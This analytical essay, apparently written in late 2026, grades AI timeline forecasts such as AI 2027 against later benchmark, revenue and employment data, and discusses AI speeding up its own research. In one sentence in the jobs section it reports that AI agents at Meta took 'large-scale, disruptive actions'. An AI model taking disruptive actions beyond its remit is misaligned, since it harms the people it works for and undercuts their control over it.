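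The qualitative grades include misses. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimate that the top American companies were within two months of each other. It also had companies keeping powerful models to themselves for longer than they do, which Kokotajlo admitted he had forgotten to mention in the grading. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. China begins merging its AI companies' research and directs most new chips to one enormous site, and there is no sign that either has happened. OpenBrain also secures itself against the best criminal hackers, a standard the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI meets.

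Even the scenario's good grades may not show whether its forecasts are better than its critics'. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they described. One sceptical reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* expected much the same as the scenario until the start of 2027 and disagreed only about what followed.

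### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model that accompanied the scenario. The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight. On this curve, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

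t(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. The forecast also barely depends on how capable today's AI is. Going from a 15-minute horizon to ten working years, which was Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, takes about 16 doublings and 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead would require 36 more doublings but add only eight months.

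The 10% figure strongly affects the forecast date even if the forecasters used the curve only up to a threshold, before it becomes infinite. The original model treated that figure as certain. titotal also showed that two curves could fit METR's 11 data points about equally well, although one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another criticism was about the published time-horizon graph. Lifland confirmed that its curve didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. After plotting actual model runs, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them, so there are now two curves to grade against.

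Lifland accepted several criticisms, though not titotal's broader objections to the method, and added uncertainty about the 10% figure. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. The team replaced the model that winter. By August 2026 it gave the most weight to coding speed-up, partly because people disagree strongly about how sharply the time-horizon curve should bend.

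The critique weakens the model more than the scenario. Lifland says on AXRP that the timelines forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and didn't generate the story. Predicted revenue can also be compared with actual revenue without the model. But his account also means that the 2027 date rested more on Kokotajlo's judgement than the technical appendices suggested.

It is still unclear whether the disputed curve was right. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that time horizons appear to be growing faster than exponentially, but that this is uncertain because METR's tests have become too easy for the best models.

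## How forecasts of stagnation and slow impact turned out

Critics of aggressive AI forecasts make three different predictions that people often confuse. Some predict stagnation, meaning that AI's abilities will soon level off, and so far they have been wrong. Others expect abilities to keep growing while the economy changes slowly, which fits the figures through late 2026. A third group thinks AI will eventually do almost all work, but only after decades. It is too early to grade that prediction, though there is some early evidence.

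### The plateau that hasn't come

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of today's AI methods. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He later told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that pure scaling (training larger models on more data with more chips) had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment.

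Training compute has diminishing returns, but this doesn't imply a plateau. Each tenfold increase in compute typically cuts a language model's prediction error by a similar percentage, so each further improvement takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. Progress continues as long as spending keeps multiplying or researchers find better methods.

The best argument for a plateau is that spending can't multiply forever. A reader who commented on a 2025 essay by Erdil expects the rapid growth in AI computing power to end between 2027 and 2033, because it has depended on chip makers switching from other customers to AI companies. The reader thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it will become much less likely to arrive soon. It is too early to test this forecast.

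Marcus was probably right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building software that lets them work as agents. Only pretraining resembles pure scaling, and even that improved partly because of better data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study that found data explained more of the gains from 2019 to 2026 than model design did, mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. But companies could use all of these methods, so the limits of one didn't stop progress.

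The stagnation view looked strongest in August 2025, when Fortune (2025) counted disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 among the warning signs of an AI bubble. Forecasts of a plateau from then on soon proved wrong. The longest time horizon more than tripled between the start of 2026 and May, and the best FrontierMath score more than doubled in the nine months to September. METR's doubling time also shortened after mid-2024, whereas it would have lengthened if progress had been levelling off.

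### "Pure fantasy"

The worst miss was in mathematics. Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of a breakthrough "pure fantasy", and AI made that breakthrough the following year.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly AI improved at math. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

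Many researchers shared Marcus's skepticism. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected a result like this around 2054. But "pure fantasy" is a stronger claim than a late median date. If Marcus meant a 1% chance, the logarithmic penalty is much larger than for the 5% that other forecasters gave. Schmidt was right about the direction, but Todd doesn't report a probability or a deadline, so one success can't show whether Schmidt is well calibrated.

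A narrower doubt about AI's mathematical creativity has held up. Patel quotes Ord's view that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. Both can be right, because proving famous conjectures required less of that kind of creativity than many people had assumed.

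### What the sceptics got right

Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars that it wouldn't be, but Musk didn't respond, and the prediction failed. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) calls this the old prediction with a later date and offers the same bet.

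At the end of 2024, Marcus also set out ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, in a discussion with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Ordinary people could do some of them, while others would take exceptional talent. In September 2026, Marcus thought AI had met approximately none. He made that count himself, before the autumn's proofs, and the deadline is still a year away.

Some people who expect very fast progress agree with much of his description of current AI. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but says AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Patel can't use GPT-6 as a video editor, even though it can solve Millennium Prize problems.

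Most of the sceptics' successful predictions were that some remarkable thing wouldn't happen by a given date. Such predictions are easy to get right if the event is far-fetched, so they deserve more credit when a serious person has predicted the opposite. Marcus deserves that credit for rejecting Musk's date. But Musk's failure didn't mean that AI was about to stall.

### Why the economy might change slowly

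Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they compare it to electricity and the internet. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they say plainly that they don't claim progress will stop, though they are often grouped with people who think AI has stalled.

They argue that several steps separate a better model from a richer economy. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and organisations then change how they work. Each step can only happen so fast. For example, a hospital can't reorganise around a new diagnostic model in the week it comes out, because it has to test the system, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

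Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They warn that readers persuaded by GPT-5's poor reception may have misunderstood their argument, which doesn't depend on models being weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test. They put no probabilities on their predictions, and they say the core of the thesis is how AI affects society, not any particular effect. They also describe it as a very weak claim. In 2025 they said it would hold even if AI began improving itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and he gave self-improving AI as an example of what could cause one. That concession is sensible, but it excludes the case of most concern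 in *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger point about the limits of forecasting. They call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly went in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded to one of the two. Trusting someone's dates for AI capabilities is therefore not enough reason to trust their dates for unemployment.

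### GDP, jobs and revenue

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them, and finds that it hasn't had one. Marcus likewise wrote in September 2026 that the global economy had "scarcely budged". He cited a Bloomberg report on the San Francisco Fed's revised estimates of total-factor productivity growth, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Productivity had grown faster in the dot-com years.

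AI assisted with 5.7% of work hours at the end of 2025. If, for illustration, it made those hours 25% more productive, total output would be 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life".

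Building AI has had a much larger effect on GDP than using it. Fortune reports an estimate by the economist Torsten Slok that data centre investment contributed as much to American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending, which is 70% of GDP. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that AI infrastructure had accounted for most of America's growth at the end of 2025. These figures are compatible with the weak productivity numbers because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it.

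The evidence on employment is mixed. A Stanford study found entry-level employment down 19% in fields affected by AI, according to an Ars Technica report collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Another Ars Technica report in the collection says Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely more on AI agents, some of which had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". AI may well be reducing the hiring of beginners in some fields, but companies still find it difficult to replace whole teams.

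Revenue is the economic measure that even aggressive forecasters underestimated. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion, or 70% more.

Revenue can grow that fast without much effect on national statistics because it started so small. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year, about 0.1% of world output. So the slow-impact view has done well on GDP so far, but so have most fast forecasts, since few predicted a visible change by 2026. The two will be easier to tell apart if revenue keeps multiplying for several more years.

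### Testing a 20-year forecast early

Erdil's essay gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with roughly a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Erdil doesn't think AI has hit a wall, and notes that most people would find these dates aggressive. A podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which took changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

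A forecast like this needs tests that can be run before its date arrives, and Erdil's reasoning provides several. Erdil starts with the total wages for jobs that Americans could do from home, about $7.4 trillion a year, and scales this up to about $20 trillion for the whole world. An AI industry that had automated all that work might earn a similar amount.

Erdil then extrapolates the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue was about $39 billion, or $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion a year would take seven doublings. Erdil considers three growth paths for that revenue and thinks the middle one is the most plausible. On that path, the growth rate drops by about 30% with each doubling, so if the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes 8.5 years. The table starts all three paths from January 2025.

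| Path of Nvidia's revenue | Annual rate in July 2026 | Time to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | $440 billion | 7 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | $400 billion | 26 years |
| Rises by $20 billion every quarter | $280 billion | About 250 years |

In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger noted that Nvidia had reported record quarterly revenue of more than $96 billion, or about $385 billion a year. That is closest to Erdil's preferred path and far above the straight line. But 18 months is too short to rule out annual doubling, because the top two paths are only about 10% apart. By January 2028 they would be at about $1.3 trillion and $760 billion, so revenue then would be a much better test.

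Another commenter on the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they get from it. Erdil's second measure, the AI industry's revenue per chip, partly answers this. In early 2025 it was only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and it hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out. Erdil expected no dramatic increase until AI had automated much of the economy, so a sharp rise before then would be evidence for an earlier date.

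Erdil also assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces, partly because its speed advantage shrinks on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. At Erdil's rough figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, humanity's total is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. All of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024 had a combined capacity of 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth as much. If AI can do a large share of remote work while its total computing power is still far below that of human brains, this part of Erdil's argument fails.

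### Can AI research speed itself up?

Erdil's biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo is over what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and makes itself much more capable without needing many more chips. Each improved AI does better research, which improves the next one. Erdil doubts this because researchers also need real-world data and computing power for experiments, so adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't help much if they all had to wait for the same chips.

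Erdil has moved towards the faster view. The 2025 essay gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubled. In November 2026 Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance of a similar feedback loop within three years (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel's summary gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI surpassing every human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, about five years earlier than the 2025 median for remote work alone.

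Patel changed his forecast much more. In July 2025, he estimated a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 (Limitless Podcast, *Dwarkesh Patel*, 2025). Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

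Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel thinks AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because a company can measure whether a new training method works and doesn't need a beautiful theory to explain it. Many advances also combine existing ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

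He also points to evidence from inside AI companies. After three months at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The critic Cindy Wu replied that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, since an AI can raise a badly chosen score without becoming more useful. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is reasonable for testing a finished system, but it doesn't remove Erdil's bottleneck, because the experiments still need chips. METR's doubling is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it is far short of tenfold and applies only to well-scoped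 tasks.

The next two years will test these views, though perhaps not decisively. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. If we take his estimate as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion would favor Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 2.5, while no explosion would favor Erdil's by a factor of only 1.6. Their expectations for 2027 are further apart. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

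## Three rules compared on the same questions

The gradings so far cover different forecasters, questions and periods, so they can't show which of the three rules works best. A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 allows a direct comparison because it has a starting value, a forecast and an outcome for each question. On its five benchmark questions, the face-value rule did best, followed by the rule that expects two-thirds of the forecast change. The no-change baseline did much worse than either.

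### The survey

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later analysed the results.

Most of the 421 respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, but 80% of those had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected AI to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly. Their timelines were much more aggressive than those of the researchers in the 2023 survey, who put a similar milestone in 2047.

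The combined forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' medians. An RE-Bench score of 0 means the AI made no improvement to the code it was given, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's reference solution, so the scores are not percentages.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
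| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, research-style mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

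Three questions have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

Four yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

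### Scoring the rules

Measured in points from the later starting value, the pace multiplier for SWE-bench Verified is

m = (80.9 − 71.7) / (88 − 71.7) = 9.2 / 16.3 = 0.56

The face-value rule predicts the whole forecast change, the moderate discount predicts two-thirds of it (a delay factor of 1.5), and the no-change baseline predicts none. On SWE-bench Verified, the moderate discount predicts a score of 82.6%, an error of 1.7 points, or 0.10 of the forecast change. The table gives this error for each rule and benchmark.

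| Benchmark | Pace multiplier | Face value | Two-thirds | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 1.74 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| Mean | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.15 |

The no-change baseline, which assumes no AI progress after January 2025, came last on every benchmark and did far worse than the respondents' unadjusted forecasts.

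The gap between the other two rules is weaker evidence for face value than it looks. The two-thirds rule loses to face value by exactly a third of the forecast change whenever a benchmark reaches its forecast, and wins by the same amount whenever the pace is below two-thirds. The difference of 0.20 between their averages therefore reflects only that face value won four benchmarks and lost one. If the two rules were equally good and the questions independent, one or the other would win at least four out of five 38% of the time.

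Two of the questions also had enough history for a rough trend baseline. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. Extending that trend in log-odds gives about 54% for the end of 2025, so the survey's 60% was closer to the outcome. The three companies' revenue had grown from roughly $1.7 billion at the end of 2023. At the same growth rate it would have reached $13 billion, so the survey's $16 billion was again closer, though far too low.

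### Does the ranking hold up?

Several choices in this calculation are debatable, so the next table repeats it with different ones.

| Version | Face value | Two-thirds | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Starting values from before o3 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| Corrected starting values | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.27 |
| Log-odds instead of percentage points | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
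| Leaving out one benchmark at a time | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.39 to 0.63 | 1.01 to 1.30 |
| Adding revenue on a log scale | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.21 |

The corrected starting values differ from the originals on two benchmarks. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because the model had five attempts at each problem, so the best accepted score in December was 62%. They later learned that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45% on Cybench, while the survey listed the record as 35%.

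Log-odds account for scores being harder to raise near the top of a benchmark. To use them for RE-Bench, the calculation divides each score by 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year, and Epoch AI first reported a score of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. Even the lower score is above the forecast, so the face-value rule would still score best on that question.

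The FrontierMath result is the least reliable, because its near-perfect median combines two groups of forecasts that were both wrong. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards, roughly 51%, was about 10 points too high. Measured from o3's 24%, the later forecast has a pace multiplier of about 0.63, so a two-thirds discount would have corrected it almost exactly. Using 0.63 for FrontierMath and leaving the other benchmarks unchanged narrows the gap between the two rules, to 0.39 for face value against 0.46 for the discount.

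The misses on the other benchmarks had specific causes. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to climb close to the maximum. Epoch AI notes that all the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined. A discount is supposed to correct a general tendency to expect too much or too little from AI, and neither mistake is an example of that.

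### Revenue, risk and public concern

For revenue, the pace multiplier on a log scale is

ln(30.4 / 4.7) / ln(16 / 4.7) = 1.87 / 1.23 = 1.52

Part of that error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If respondents had been given $6.4 billion and predicted the same 3.4-fold growth, they would have forecast about $22 billion, and the pace multiplier would have been 1.27. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how she multiplied the survey's starting value by an expected growth rate to get about $17 billion.

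The error on public concern was in the opposite direction. The share of Americans naming technology as the top problem rose by only 11% of the forecast change, so the no-change baseline beat both other rules. This result depends on the months chosen. Using the December 2025 poll alone, the share was 1%, the rise was 35% of the forecast change, and the two-thirds discount narrowly wins.

On the three risk questions, the respondents' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Lowering their probabilities would have worsened the score, because all three events happened. The score depends heavily on the weapons question and improves to 0.14 without it. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to mark that question as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its risk framework.

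The respondents' ranges show a similar difference between benchmarks and revenue. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the outcome. The average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires. On revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome.

### A bolder group

A discount might still help with the most aggressive respondents. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But their scores were only slightly worse, and Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance.

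Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* is a rough stand-in for the boldest respondents. A much smaller group answered the same questions, with 8 to 15 people on each benchmark question. In early 2025, their combined forecasts were higher on all five.

| Benchmark | Metaculus forecast | Pace multiplier | Face value | Two-thirds | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
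| SWE-bench Verified | 89.3% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Cybench | 70.3% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| OSWorld | 70.8% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| FrontierMath | 65.7% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

For this group, face value and the discount are effectively tied. Leaving out FrontierMath puts face value ahead, and leaving out Cybench puts the discount ahead. A milder discount, to about 80% of the forecast change, would have beaten both, but nobody could have known to choose it in advance.

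These errors can't be compared directly with those in the earlier table, because a bolder forecast makes the unit of measurement larger. On the four benchmarks scored in percentage points, the Metaculus forecasts missed by an average of 11.7 points, compared with 10.1 for the AI Digest survey. Both groups forecast revenue of about $16 billion, which was far too low.

### Whose forecast, and of what?

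The same discount would have hurt readers of the survey's median but helped readers of *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's first grading put progress at 65% of the forecast pace, which the discount would have matched almost exactly. The case is less clear under the August revision by Lifland and colleagues, which put the pace at 70% to 90%, because the discount is more accurate than face value only if the true pace is below 83%. By Todd's rule of thumb, company leaders' predictions took one to three times as long as stated to come true, so some discount would usually have helped.

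OSWorld allows a comparison on a single benchmark. AI reached 62% in late September 2025, which missed the scenario's August target but passed the survey's December median three months early. That score comes from the corrected version of the test, and *Checking in on AI-2027* shows why scores are hard to convert between the two versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored eight points higher on the corrected version, but OpenAI's Operator scored seven points lower.

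A discount may not suit everything a person forecasts, either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in the survey, and 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. Two colleagues finished in the top 16. All three did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, where it was slower. Discounting all their answers because *AI 2027* was running late would have made some of their best answers worse.

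Cotra's record shows that a correction can go out of date within months. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were nearly all too high, so in January 2026 a reader might well have discounted her next set. But by August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching the milestones she had forecast for that year 30% to 50% faster than expected. Those milestones included organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad, so they aren't directly comparable with benchmark scores. Cotra also warns that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

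Five related questions from one year can't show which rule is best. The same few models set most of the records, and Epoch AI finds that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the five questions would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The end date also matters, because the best FrontierMath score more than doubled in the nine months after it.

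AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The new forecasts come due at the end of December. Anyone defending a discount, or the lack of one, can choose a factor from the 2025 results now and score it unchanged on the 2026 survey.

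## Whether a discount learned on short forecasts carries over to AGI dates

Even a delay factor that does well on the 2026 survey will have proved itself only on forecasts about a year ahead. Applying it to an AGI date takes a further argument:

1. A source's one-year forecasts came true late by a factor of k.
2. The same causes act on its longer forecasts.
3. A reader should therefore stretch its AGI date by k.

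The AI Futures Project reasoned roughly this way in February 2026, when it projected the rest of the *AI 2027* story at 65% of its original pace. By November the group thought AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the story's schedule.

### Do the premises hold?

Measured discount factors vary by source and period, so there is no single k to carry over to AGI dates. The factor for *AI 2027* dropped within six months, and the benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey needed no discount.

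The second premise is harder to defend. Some causes of lateness, such as a product launch that slips by three months, add a fixed delay that barely affects a long forecast. An AGI forecast can also fail for reasons that one-year benchmark questions don't cover, such as AI staying bad at choosing which research problems matter.

Checking whether the discount carries over would require comparing the same people's short forecasts and AGI forecasts after both had come due. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, and there are none for AGI itself. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy showed no correlation with their views on long-term risk, but that is indirect evidence from a small set of questions.

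Skill can also fail to carry over between types of question. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse. A bias may carry over better than a skill, since an optimist can be optimistic in forecasts of any length, but nobody has shown that it carries over in a fixed proportion.

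Even if k were right on average, the range around the date should widen. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, the typical error was five times as large for forecasts ten years ahead as for forecasts one year ahead.

### When AI speeds up its own development

A constant factor can still work despite feedback if slow progress also delays AI's help with the research, as in one version of the earlier Automated Coder example. The factor changes when the forecaster has misjudged how strong that help is.

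Let x be the amount of progress so far, measured in years of progress at the historical rate. Suppose the pace at any moment is a × e^(bx), where a is the starting pace and b is the strength of the feedback. The time needed to reach x is then

t(x) = (1 − e^(−bx)) / (ab)

In the invented example below, the forecaster assumes a = 1 and b = 0.2. The last three columns give the delay factor if that assumption is wrong.

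| Progress needed | Forecast wait | Slow throughout (a = 0.7, b = 0.2) | Slow start, strong feedback (a = 0.7, b = 0.5) | Right start, no feedback (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years' worth | 0.5 years | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 2 years' worth | 1.6 years | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 4 years' worth | 2.8 years | 1.43 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| 6 years' worth | 3.5 years | 1.43 | 0.78 | 1.72 |

The strong-feedback world would be well behind schedule on the early milestones, and the no-feedback world would be almost on time. The reverse would be true for the later milestones. Grading early milestones mostly measures the starting pace, while an AGI date depends heavily on the feedback.

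### METR's estimate and the November update

The best evidence on the feedback comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

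METR guessed that AI itself was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Simple arithmetic turns this into an AI-driven pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues arrived at the same figure, 1.7 times the historical pace, in their update of 10 November, and it surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a pace that high in November 2026 below 4%.

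The team used its model to reproduce the approximate trends of *AI 2027* for comparison. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the reproduced scenario reaches 1.7 around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies. Measured from the scenario's publication, the wait was 24 months in the reproduced scenario and 19 months by METR's estimate, a delay factor of 0.8. Applying the February factor of 1.5 would have put that pace in April 2028.

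Research speed-up was one of the scenario's worst categories in February, but the authors based that grade on their own guess of the speed-up, and they relied on METR for the November grade.

### Why 1.7 is a lot

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the case of a doubling.

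Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

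With experiment compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so working two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

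Conversely, a reader who can't believe that Anthropic's researchers get ten times as much done has reason to doubt METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI causes. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, though such self-reports may be too high.

### How thin the evidence is

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A published curve supports the 1.9, but the 80%, and therefore the 1.7, rests largely on METR's judgement of material that readers cannot see.

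| Anthropic's pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | AI-driven pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.60 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3. At an overall pace of 1.3, the AI-driven figure falls within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The lead over *AI 2027* could then disappear.

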